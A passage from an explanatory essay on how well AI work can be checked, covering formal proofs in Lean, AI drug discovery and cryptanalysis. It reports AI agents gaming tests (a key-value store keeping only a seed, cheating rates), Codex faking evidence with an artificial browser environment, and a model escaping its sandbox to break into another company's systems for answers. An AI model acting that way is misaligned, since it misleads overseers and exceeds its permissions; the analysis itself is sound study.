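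Benchmarks have also become more ambitious. Willison (2025) noted that in March 2025 JetBrains Research found promising results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dafny, Nagini and Verus, three systems for writing verified code. By September 2026, *SWE-Proof* (2026) was testing whether models could fix real software issues and supply machine-checked proofs.

Some verified code is already in production. AWS runs a service that protects people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics about them, and 12,000 lines of Lean prove that the code generates the noise correctly. Microsoft is verifying parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, by automatically translating the Rust code into Lean. AI helps with the proofs, while experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions. AWS is also developing a verified compiler for its Trainium AI chips, whose instruction set changes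 several times a week, too often for proofs written at the pace of seL4's to keep up.

Formal methods that take less work can also find bugs in programs that nobody plans to verify completely. Lorica describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used a few prompts to have Claude apply such methods to a software kit for building AI agents. Claude proposed 16 bug fixes, including some for bugs that appear only when events happen in an unexpected order.

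### The database that stopped storing data

A coding agent can pass a test by writing good code or by exploiting a flaw in the test. Researchers at Berkeley saw an agent exploit such a flaw when it tried to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark computed its test values from a seed, a starting number that determines them all. The agent's program stored only the seed and recomputed each value when the benchmark requested it. The program passed every correctness test and ran about six times as fast, but it would have lost any real customer's data.

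This is proxy gaming, which AI researchers often call reward hacking. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trace it to two gaps. The *requirement gap* occurs when the written requirements omit or misstate something users need. Here, nobody had written that the database must store whatever values it receives, and the researchers admit that they would not have thought to. The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones, in this case the use of predictable values. Unpredictable values would have defeated this trick, but another trick could still have exploited the missing requirement.

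A human engineer knows without being told that a database has to store data. AI agents lack some of this background knowledge. They also try far more programs, and each test score helps them learn what the tests reward. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) lists nine tricks for raising test scores from four runs in which agents built key-value stores. In another project, an optimizer that was supposed to balance the load among the specialized parts of an AI model raised its score by sending some of them no work.

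Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on the setting. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of AI agents cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Mawer then planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5% in that setting. No run removed it either. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself. Both results fit this conclusion, but the experiments used different agents and tasks, so they cannot settle it.

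Benchmark scores also give credit for some wrong programs. Even in a screened version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. That figure doesn't distinguish attempts to game the benchmark from mistakes.

Agents sometimes fake the evidence that a person would use to check them. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu asked OpenAI's agent Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named a change and supplied a convincing video in which the bug appeared only after that change. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the effect. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI company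 Hugging Face to look for the answers.

AI reviewers catch ordinary defects, but a reviewer that reads the same incomplete requirements may well miss the same omission, as Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*.

### Do proofs stop the gaming?

De Moura argues that an AI model can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without solving the problem, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. This is right for the key-value store as long as someone states the correct theorem, which is that reading any name returns the value last saved under it, whatever that value is. The agent's program fails for every value the seed doesn't generate, so nobody could prove this theorem about it.

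But Lean cannot supply a requirement that people forgot. If the specification had required correct answers only for the benchmark's values, the agent could have proved that its useless database met the specification. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that formal methods "shift the gaps but do not close them". *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reaches a similar view. It describes four gaps between what people want and what software does in use, and says verification closes only the one between the specification and the program. For the others, the paper recommends that people approve the specification, and that developers hide the checks from the agent writing the code and revise their assumptions once the software is running.

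AI agents can also game a goal that the proof doesn't cover. GenDB-V, a system from Cornell, uses AI agents to write database engines and then formally verifies them. Its reported average speeds, for programs that each handle one type of query, were 22 to 61 times those of two existing engines, DuckDB and Umbra. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) recounts how Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, investigated the claim. Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to answer the 22 queries in a standard benchmark, and reading the data from memory takes about 280 of those milliseconds. An engine that read all the data could therefore be at most about twice as fast.

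Most of the gain came from preparing the data for each query in advance. Some of the code also relied on how the benchmark numbers its rows. The proof guarantees correct answers for any database, but the code would not run as fast for a customer whose rows are numbered differently. A general-purpose engine from the same project was 1.27 to 3.4 times as fast as its rivals, a more useful figure for someone who cannot predict every query.

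Both gaps can close when people can state everything they want. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and drops any final carry. It has 65,536 possible inputs and exactly one right answer for each. A proof that the circuit always gives the right answer is enough for a buyer who cares only about the sums, but if the buyer also cares about power consumption or heat, the specification needs to include them.

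### When the computer doesn't run what the theorem describes

As with con-leche, a theorem about a program concerns its source code, but the computer runs a compiled version. The two can differ, as in the bug behind the nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Ilunga, of the security firm Trail of Bits, reported in September 2026. Given an extremely large starting position, Lean's text-slicing function is defined to return an empty string, since there is no text there, but the compiled code returned the entire original text.

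A Lean feature called `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Ilunga used Lean's ordinary evaluation to prove that the slice was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it contained text. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including a false one. Because `native_decide` adds an entry to the list of axioms a proof depends on, mathematicians can spot proofs that use it and reject them.

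That precaution doesn't protect someone who runs verified software, because the program runs as compiled code whether or not its proof uses `native_decide`. Even if a programmer had proved that a function never reveals more than one character of a password, the compiled function could still have returned the whole password when given a very large position. Lean's developers fixed the memory error about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

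One way to reduce this risk is to prove the compiler correct too, as CompCert's developers did for C. The privacy code at AWS avoids Lean's compiler, but its users then have to trust the tool that extracts the code from Lean. Proofs can also depend on assumptions about hardware. For example, a proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that a disk has saved its data when it reports having done so, but some disks have reported saving data when they hadn't.

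### The case for a verified software stack

De Moura wants programmers to rebuild the software that everything else depends on, with proofs included. His list starts with cryptography, followed by basic libraries, databases such as SQLite, the code that reads web traffic, and compilers. AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and even careful review misses serious bugs. For two years, reviewers missed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of people.

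Proofs also make it easier to combine components. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together because they make different assumptions. If both have proofs against a shared specification, the combination has the properties that the specification guarantees. Signal, the maker of the messaging app, is working with Lean's developers and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify one such component, its encryption protocol and the Rust code that implements it.

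Writing the specification can be easier than it sounds. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification. AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result. Someone still has to check that specification. Senjak (2018) faced this problem when writing a formal specification of Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses. The published standard was hard to read, and no proof could show that the formal version matched it, so Senjak tested the specification on a standard collection of files.

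The main objection is that most software has no agreed specification. Compression has a published standard, but a shop's website or a hospital's booking system does not, and people often discover what they want only by using the software. For example, a company may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent issues a four-figure refund.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives some idea of how much programmers leave unsaid. In this benchmark, maintainers of open-source projects set the criteria for accepting a change to their code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. Before anyone could prove that code meets such a constraint, someone would have to notice it and write it down.

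In practice, proofs may cover little of an ordinary web application. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site that Claude Code wrote in Lean. The site passes the official tests for both the website and the interface behind it, but only a few of its properties have proofs. Its database and password handling also use C libraries, which Lean cannot check.

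De Moura accepts that specifying a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic, but says a formal specification at least makes the value choices visible. Kleppmann adds that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. Both points are fair, but they help only people who already know what they want the software to do.

It is more practical to prove a few important properties and test the rest. The owners of a payment system may disagree about its screens and fees, but they can agree that a transfer must never lose money and that no customer should pay twice for one purchase. For everything else, Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing changes to a small group of users first, monitoring the results and keeping a way to undo the changes. When something goes wrong, the developers can add the missing requirement to the specification before the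 agent tries again.

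## Is drug discovery verifiable enough?

Drug discovery has a strong final check, the large clinical trial, but each trial takes so long and costs so much that a company can test only a few drugs. It picks those few using cheaper checks, such as computer predictions, tests on cells and animal studies, which poorly predict what a drug will do in patients. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials are never approved, according to Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*. Nearly all of them had done well in the cheaper checks. AI has made it much cheaper to propose candidates, but there is little evidence so far that it has made the early checks better at predicting results in patients.

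### From a computer score to a phase III trial

Most drugs work by binding to a *target*, usually a protein involved in the disease. A candidate drug normally goes through six checks before a regulator considers it. The trial sizes and durations below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the costs are order-of-magnitude estimates.

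| Check | What it measures | Rough cost | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed binding | How tightly the molecule should bind to its target | Cents to tens of dollars per molecule | Seconds to a day |
| Laboratory assay | Whether it really binds, or changes cells in a dish | About a dollar for a molecule in stock, thousands for a new one | Days to weeks |
| Animal study | Toxicity, and the effect on an animal with a similar disease | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars | Weeks to a year |
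| Phase I trial | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Millions | Several months |
| Phase II trial | Signs of benefit and side effects, in up to several hundred patients | Tens of millions | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase III trial | Benefit and safety against a placebo or another treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients | Tens to hundreds of millions | 1 to 4 years |

According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase I, 33% from phase II and 25% to 30% from phase III. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering phase I about a 6% chance of getting through all three. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower success rate for cancer drugs, 4.1%, and an average of 14 years from choosing a target to approval. It also cites an estimate that an approved cancer drug costs $85 million to develop, or $595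 million including failed programmes, which means about six-sevenths of the spending goes to drugs that fail.

The early checks are fast because they leave out most of the problem. A computer can estimate in seconds how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. But the molecule helps a patient only if the body absorbs it, the liver doesn't break it down too soon, enough of it reaches the right tissue, it does no serious harm elsewhere, and the protein drives the disease. Tests on cells cover a little more of these conditions and tests on mice cover more still, but the mice often have an artificial version of the disease that researchers induced in a few weeks.

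Even the binding predictions are least trustworthy for new molecules, which are what a generator is supposed to supply. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes an independent assessment of AI models that predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein. The assessment used structures released after the models' training data ended, and accuracy depended strongly on how similar each structure was to the training examples.

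A phase III trial is slow because it measures what patients care about. If it takes a year to tell whether a patient is getting worse, the trial takes at least a year, and more computing can't shorten it. The trial also needs many patients, because people vary. Suppose the yearly loss of breathing capacity in a lung disease varies between patients with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres, and a drug reduces that loss by 100 millilitres. With the usual statistical thresholds, the trial needs about 21 × (300/100)², or roughly 190 patients, in each group. If the drug reduces the loss by only 50 millilitres, the trial needs about 760 in each group.

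In return, the error rates are both low and known in advance, which isn't true of any early check. A trial of this design accepts a useless drug about 2.5% of the time and misses a drug with the assumed benefit 10% of the time. If two such trials must both succeed, a useless drug gets through about once in 1,600 attempts.

### Why small differences between tests matter

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who became an investment analyst, named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline happened even though research tools were improving. The number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

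In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) proposed an explanation based on *predictive validity*, the correlation between a test's score for a drug candidate and how well the drug works in people. A test with a predictive validity of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a predictive validity of 0 ranks them no better than chance. Predictive validity differs from reliability, because a mouse test may give the same result every time it is repeated and still be poor at predicting how well a drug works in patients.

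They modelled drug research as a series of filters. Good drugs are so rare among the possible molecules that the filters have to raise the odds of a good candidate enormously. In the model, raising predictive validity by 0.1, say from 0.5 to 0.6, often improved the chosen candidates more than testing ten times as many, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. Most people who work with these tests would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

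Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one simulation, a tenth of all candidates were good drugs and each test passed its top-scoring tenth. A single test with a predictive validity of 0.9 found one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests at 0.6 found one for every 70. Four tests at 0.3 found one for about every 739, and half of the candidates that passed all four were bad.

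Tests can also share errors. If a cell test and a mouse test both rest on the same mistaken idea about a disease, a drug that passes the first will tend to pass the second, and researchers may take the agreement as confirmation. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can even make the final selection worse if that test mostly repeats the first and correlates weakly with results in patients.

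Scannell, Bosley and colleagues extended the argument with historical examples in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022). Around 1930, researchers looked for antibacterial drugs by giving a few hundred compounds to live animals. This was more productive than the screens of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which tested about ten million compounds against isolated targets. A better test also made it practical to develop hepatitis C drugs that act directly on the virus. Researchers first had to find a way to make the virus's genetic material copy itself reliably in cell cultures, where they could test candidates.

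Good tests may also fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Models of stomach acid secretion led to safe and effective drugs, which left little reason to look for more. Cancer cell lines have remained in use for decades, partly because they have not led to enough good drugs to make further testing unnecessary. Scannell and Bosley suspect that this pattern lowered the average quality of the tests still in use, and that the decline offset the gains in speed.

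That is a plausible explanation of Eroom's law, but it would be very hard to confirm. Scannell also blames stricter regulation, wasteful spending and the need for each new drug to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones. Hardly anyone can measure predictive validity directly, because only a tiny fraction of candidates reach patients. Those candidates were all chosen because they scored well, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. A software developer can measure a checker's error rates on a few dozen answers already known to be right or wrong, but a drug company would need results in people for hundreds of candidates to distinguish a predictive validity of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

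### A thousand candidates or a million?

A simple calculation shows how the quality of a test trades off against the number of candidates. Suppose a candidate's score *S* and its true quality *Q* both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *r*. Then

*Q* = *rS* + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and doesn't depend on the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest score selects for a high *S* but does nothing to select for favourable noise. The expected quality of the best-scoring of *N* candidates is therefore *r* × *m*(*N*), where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from the bell curve. The last three columns of the table give that expected quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

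| Candidates, *N* | *m*(*N*) | *r* = 0.33 | *r* = 0.50 | *r* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.07 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.60 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Screening a thousand candidates with a test at *r* = 0.50 works as well as screening a million with a test at *r* = 0.33. Screening a thousand at 0.60 works as well as screening ten thousand at 0.50, which agrees with Scannell and Bosley's rule that raising *r* by 0.1 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates.

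Even the better of two searches may not find a good drug. If only one candidate in a thousand is good enough to help patients, a good one must be at least about 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The winner among a thousand candidates has roughly a 5% chance of being that good at *r* = 0.50, and more than a one-in-three chance at *r* = 0.90.

Using AI just to generate more candidates brings small and shrinking returns. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the best score by 1.62 standard deviations, but at *r* = 0.33 it raises expected quality by only 0.53. If the larger search also lowers *r* from 0.50 to 0.33, the extra 999,000 candidates don't improve expected quality.

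Such a fall in *r* is quite possible, because a generator that optimizes a computed score will find molecules that the score wrongly rates highly, which is another form of proxy gaming. Scannell and Bosley argue more generally that testing more candidates, or testing them faster, makes sense only if it doesn't meaningfully reduce predictive validity.

The value of a better binding model is also limited by how well binding predicts benefit to patients. If a computed score predicts benefit only through its prediction of binding, then its predictive validity, meaning its correlation with benefit, is the score's correlation with real binding multiplied by real binding's correlation with benefit. If those correlations are 0.6 and 0.3, the score's predictive validity is 0.18. A perfect binding model would raise it only to 0.3.

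The calculation assumes that every candidate comes from the same population, which leaves out a possible advantage of AI. A generator trained on past drugs may propose better molecules on average, before any are tested. This works best for properties with plenty of past measurements, such as solubility or liver toxicity. Far fewer examples are available for learning whether blocking a particular protein will slow a particular disease.

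A good test is also more valuable when candidates are easy to generate. Raising *r* by 0.1 adds 0.32 standard deviations when there are a thousand candidates and 0.49 when there are a million. A company with a very good generator therefore gains more from improving its tests than a company without one.

### Phase I tests the molecule, phase II tests the idea

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports the first count of trial outcomes for AI-discovered drugs. By the end of 2023, 24 drugs from companies built around AI had completed phase I, and 21 of them had succeeded. Four of the ten that had completed phase II had succeeded.

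AI-discovered drugs have a phase I success rate of 88%, while Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) gives an average of 40% to 65% for other drugs. In phase II, AI-discovered drugs have a success rate of 40%, about the same as the industry's usual rate.

Both samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 69% to 96% for phase I and from 17% to 69% for phase II. The phase I comparison also depends on the baseline. If the true rate were the FDA's 70%, chance alone would produce 21 or more successes out of 24 about 4% of the time. AI-discovered drugs probably do better in phase I, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

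The difference between the phases makes sense because they test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule, how much of it reaches the blood and how long it stays there. Chemists have measured these properties, or close substitutes for them, for many molecules, so AI models have plenty of data to learn from. Phase II is usually the first real test of the biological hypothesis that acting on this target will help people with this disease, so even a well-designed molecule fails in phase II if it acts on the wrong target.

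Jayatunga and colleagues argue from the phase I results that AI is very good at designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties. Sceptics object that AI companies often chose well-understood targets, already known from other companies' drugs to be fairly safe to block. Some companies also proposed new uses for existing drugs, and these repurposed drugs made up most of the AI clinical pipeline before 2020, though only about 15% of it by 2023. A repurposed drug has often passed safety tests already, so its success in phase I is weak evidence of AI's ability.

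The objection is a good one, and it makes the phase II results look worse, because an average success rate is disappointing if the targets were easier than average. But nobody has compared AI companies with other companies working on the same targets, so we can't tell from the count how much of the phase I advantage comes from better molecules and how much from safer choices of target.

A better phase I record would also have a limited effect on the number of new medicines. With the FDA's rates for the other phases, increasing phase I success from 70% to 88% would raise a drug's overall chance of success from about 6% to 8%. Even if every drug passed phase I, that chance would be only 9%. Doubling the phase II success rate instead would double the overall chance from its current 6%.

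Reviews published in 2026 have not found the improvement in phase II that this would take. Khairil and colleagues report that AI may cut early discovery time by 30% to 70%, but that the chance of approval remains in the industry's usual range of about 8% to 12%. That estimate is more a projection than a track record, since AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of its last check on November 18, 2026. Stańczak and Niazi also conclude that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate in clinical trials. In September, the journalists Primack and Rychlewski (2026) concluded that AI is not yet driving drug development.

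The time savings are still useful. If early discovery takes four of the fourteen years it takes to develop a drug, halving it saves two years. The other ten years depend mostly on the later checks.

### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

AI contributed more to rentosertib than to most drugs credited to AI. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to look for a target and chose a protein called TNIK, which no approved drug had been designed to block. The company used another AI system to design molecules to block TNIK, and chemists then made and tested the most promising ones. It took about 18 months to go from the start of the target search to a candidate ready for formal safety studies.

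Insilico then ran a 12-week phase IIa trial, a small early version of phase II, with 71 patients in China, mainly to test safety. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the disease progresses. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20, according to the trial's 2025 report in *Nature Medicine*.

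The result is encouraging but far from decisive. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a true difference between the two groups of between about −10 and 250 millilitres, so the drug may have had no effect. IntuitionLabs, a software company that works with drug makers, quotes the report as acknowledging that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase II about as often as others.

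Insilico Medicine began the phase III trial in July 2026, according to *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and reported the first patient's dose on September 9 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Bristol Myers Squibb's phase III trial of admilparant, another drug for the same disease, gives an idea of what such a trial involves. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that it followed about 1,255 adults for 52 weeks, nearly 18 times as many patients as the earlier rentosertib trial and more than four times as long. Even then, the result was not entirely clear, because the 60-milligram dose produced a statistically significant benefit but the 120-milligram dose did not.

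If rentosertib's trial is similar, a result is unlikely before 2028. Success would be the best evidence yet that AI can both choose a target and design a molecule, though one drug cannot establish a success rate.

### Zasocitinib: a known target and a better molecule

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It is a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes red, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that relays inflammatory signals. The company Nimbus discovered it, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion.

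Zasocitinib has done well in phase III trials. Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*, describes two trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, that compared it with a placebo and with an older drug, apremilast. After 16 weeks, 77% and 74% of the patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear scalps, compared with 7% and 13% on the placebo. A third trial compared it with deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu and which also blocks TYK2. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib. The FDA has given the application a priority review and is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

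Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is open to dispute, though many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug if the FDA approves it. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations of binding, and that there is no agreed standard for what counts as AI-discovered. Researchers already had good reason to think that blocking TYK2 would treat psoriasis, so software didn't choose an unfamiliar target. Deucravacitinib, which also blocks TYK2 and has been on sale since 2022, has confirmed that the approach works.

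The hard part was finding a molecule that blocks TYK2 strongly without also blocking several closely related proteins. Simulation can help with this because it is a question about binding. Because the link between TYK2 and the disease was largely settled, a good binding score was also a much better predictor of benefit to patients than it would be for a new target. Zasocitinib's results are therefore good evidence for computational design of molecules, but almost no evidence about whether AI can find the right target. Most drugs that reach phase II fail because their target was wrong.

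### When the idea was wrong

REC-994 shows how a promising idea can pass every early check and still fail in patients. The drug was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of fragile blood vessels in the brain can bleed. The founders of Recursion, an AI drug company, switched off a gene linked to the disease in human cells and used image-analysis software to look for compounds that made the cells look healthy again. One of those compounds, REC-994, also reduced the damage in mice. It was an existing chemical, so the software's contribution was to match it to this disease, and a phase II trial tests whether such a match works in patients.

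Recursion gave the drug or a placebo to 62 patients. It was safe, and after a year brain scans suggested that the lesions were shrinking at the higher dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. The results in cells and mice had been misleading, and so had the first year of results in patients.

Other failures have been more abrupt. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 failed to show a benefit in a trial in April 2023, and the company laid off about 180 people, according to IntuitionLabs. In January 2020, DSP-1181, which Exscientia helped design, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers had abandoned it by January 2022.

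Some failures come from the molecule itself. Schrödinger, whose simulation software Nimbus used to find zasocitinib, stopped work on the cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment. A good binding prediction doesn't rule out a dangerous effect elsewhere in the body.

This counts against the idea that a good enough search of molecules and data can replace trials. It doesn't show that AI-discovered drugs fail more often than others, since most drugs fail.

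### Can better models of disease fix the early checks?

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that AI will improve the tests as well as the candidates. Scannell agrees that it could. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth that the best approach is to build a test that captures the right biology, then use AI to run it on more candidates or get more information from it. He is enthusiastic about several companies that start with human data or work on predicting toxicity, though he advises three of the firms he names.

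He thinks many of the first AI drug companies did this the other way round, choosing tests because they produced data quickly and suited automation, without asking whether they resembled the disease in people. Feeding AI with data from such tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He also thinks a shortage of good data often holds biology back more than a shortage of good algorithms, and new data can take a long time to collect.

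Scannell contrasts these companies with the chemists who developed ulcer drugs in the early 1970s. They tested some of their compounds in live animals, so a single experiment measured stomach acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it protected them from the later, common mistake of optimizing molecules for tight binding first and discovering too late that the molecules were poor drugs in other respects.

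Even a company that knows how to build a better test may have little reason to pay for it. Cancer researchers told Scannell that once they publish early trial results and reveal their target, competitors can make drugs for the same target without having paid for the disease model that led to it. Academics also have little incentive to check whether a mouse model predicts human results, because the work is slow and dull and rarely leads to a prestigious paper.

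The standard way of valuing drugs makes this worse. Companies usually multiply a drug's possible profit by its chance of passing each stage, then subtract the expected costs. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) compare two phase II trials that have the same chance of success, but one uses a far more informative measurement. Passing the more informative trial is much stronger evidence for the drug, yet the standard method gives both drugs the same value.

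Their alternative separates the chance of passing a test from how informative a pass is. In one example, where the chance of passing is 39% whatever the test's predictive validity, improving a very bad test helps much more than improving a good one. Raising the predictive validity from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a drug that passes 18% more likely to earn a good return, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 1.5% more likely.

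Without better tests, more drug candidates will mostly mean longer queues for trials. Trials need patients, doctors and money, and AI has not made any of these much more plentiful. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase II to a single-lane toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no faster than an old Toyota. It cites the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for drug discovery but expects an abundance of candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

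Scannell's case against volume is strong, because it follows from fairly simple mathematics and fits the clinical record so far. His pessimism about incentives is less certain, because a large company that develops drugs for the same disease over many years could keep much of the benefit of a better test. He acknowledges that some companies already do this work very well, and hepatitis C shows that a single good test can change a field quickly.

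Combining imperfect tests that fail for different reasons may also make them more informative. Scannell co-founded a company, Etheros, after seeing positive results for its type of compound in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies on macaques, rats, mice and pigs. The animals had very different kinds of nerve damage, so the studies were unlikely to share a flaw. This reasoning follows from his theory about overlapping errors, but he has a financial interest, and the compounds have not yet been shown to work in patients.

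The quickest way to validate a new disease model is to test it on old drugs, some that worked in patients and some that failed, and see whether it can distinguish the two groups. That takes months instead of years. But many diseases have few successful drugs to include, and the failed drugs had all passed earlier tests, so they don't represent the millions of molecules an AI generator might propose. For those molecules, the only way to learn whether the model is right is to take some that it predicts will work through phase II trials.

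## Which other kinds of work can be checked well enough?

Most work is harder to check than a Lean proof and easier to check than a new drug. The table gives rough ratings for eight kinds of work. False acceptances matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a result.

| Work | Objective verdict? | Delay | Cost per check | False acceptances | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalysis, if the attack can run | Yes | Minutes to hours | Computing time | Almost none | Complete |
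| Algorithm search | Yes | Seconds to hours | Usually cents to dollars | Almost none with an exact evaluator, many with a leaky one | Complete for many mathematical problems, partial for most software |
| Rebuilding a game from the finished program | Yes | Seconds | Almost nothing | Almost none for the game's behaviour | Omits readability |
| Chip design | Yes for logic | Hours to weeks in simulation, months for a real chip | Dollars to millions | Rare for small circuits, common for whole chips | Good for logic, weaker for heat and power |
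| Materials discovery | Mostly | Days to make a sample, years to prove it useful | Hundreds of dollars or more | Common when software interprets the measurements | Partial |
| Medical diagnosis | Often | Days to years | Tens to thousands of dollars | Vary widely by disease | Good for naming the disease, weaker for choosing a treatment |
| Legal research | Yes for citations, partly for arguments | Minutes to hours, months for a court | A lawyer's time | Few for invented cases, more for misread ones | Partial |
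| Advice or strategy | Rarely | Months to years | The cost of following the advice | Mostly unknown | Poor |

### An attack that anyone can run

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in encryption and related methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let people sign messages with a secret key so that anyone can confirm who signed them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

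HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Claude found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

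That is little enough work for the attack to be run in practice. A sceptic can check it by generating a random key pair, publishing only the public key and seeing whether the attack recovers the secret one. An attack that doesn't work has essentially no chance of passing this test. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, so the claim about them rests on a mathematical argument. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed that argument and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

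The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can ever run it. Claude discovered the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. A later attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was much more confident in the LEA attack, although it was newer and less studied.

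The opposite claim, that a scheme is secure, has no such test. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years and still accepted a scheme with a serious weakness. An AI model that designs ciphers would therefore be much harder to rely on than one that breaks them.

### Searching for a higher score

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Wei used as an example, works on problems where a program can score each attempt:

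1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores solutions.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best ones join the collection that the model draws on in the next round.

The language model itself doesn't change. All the learning is in the growing collection of programs.

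Mathematicians applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, and it rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, according to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Later systems have made this kind of search cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten records for packing circles, at a total cost of $28.

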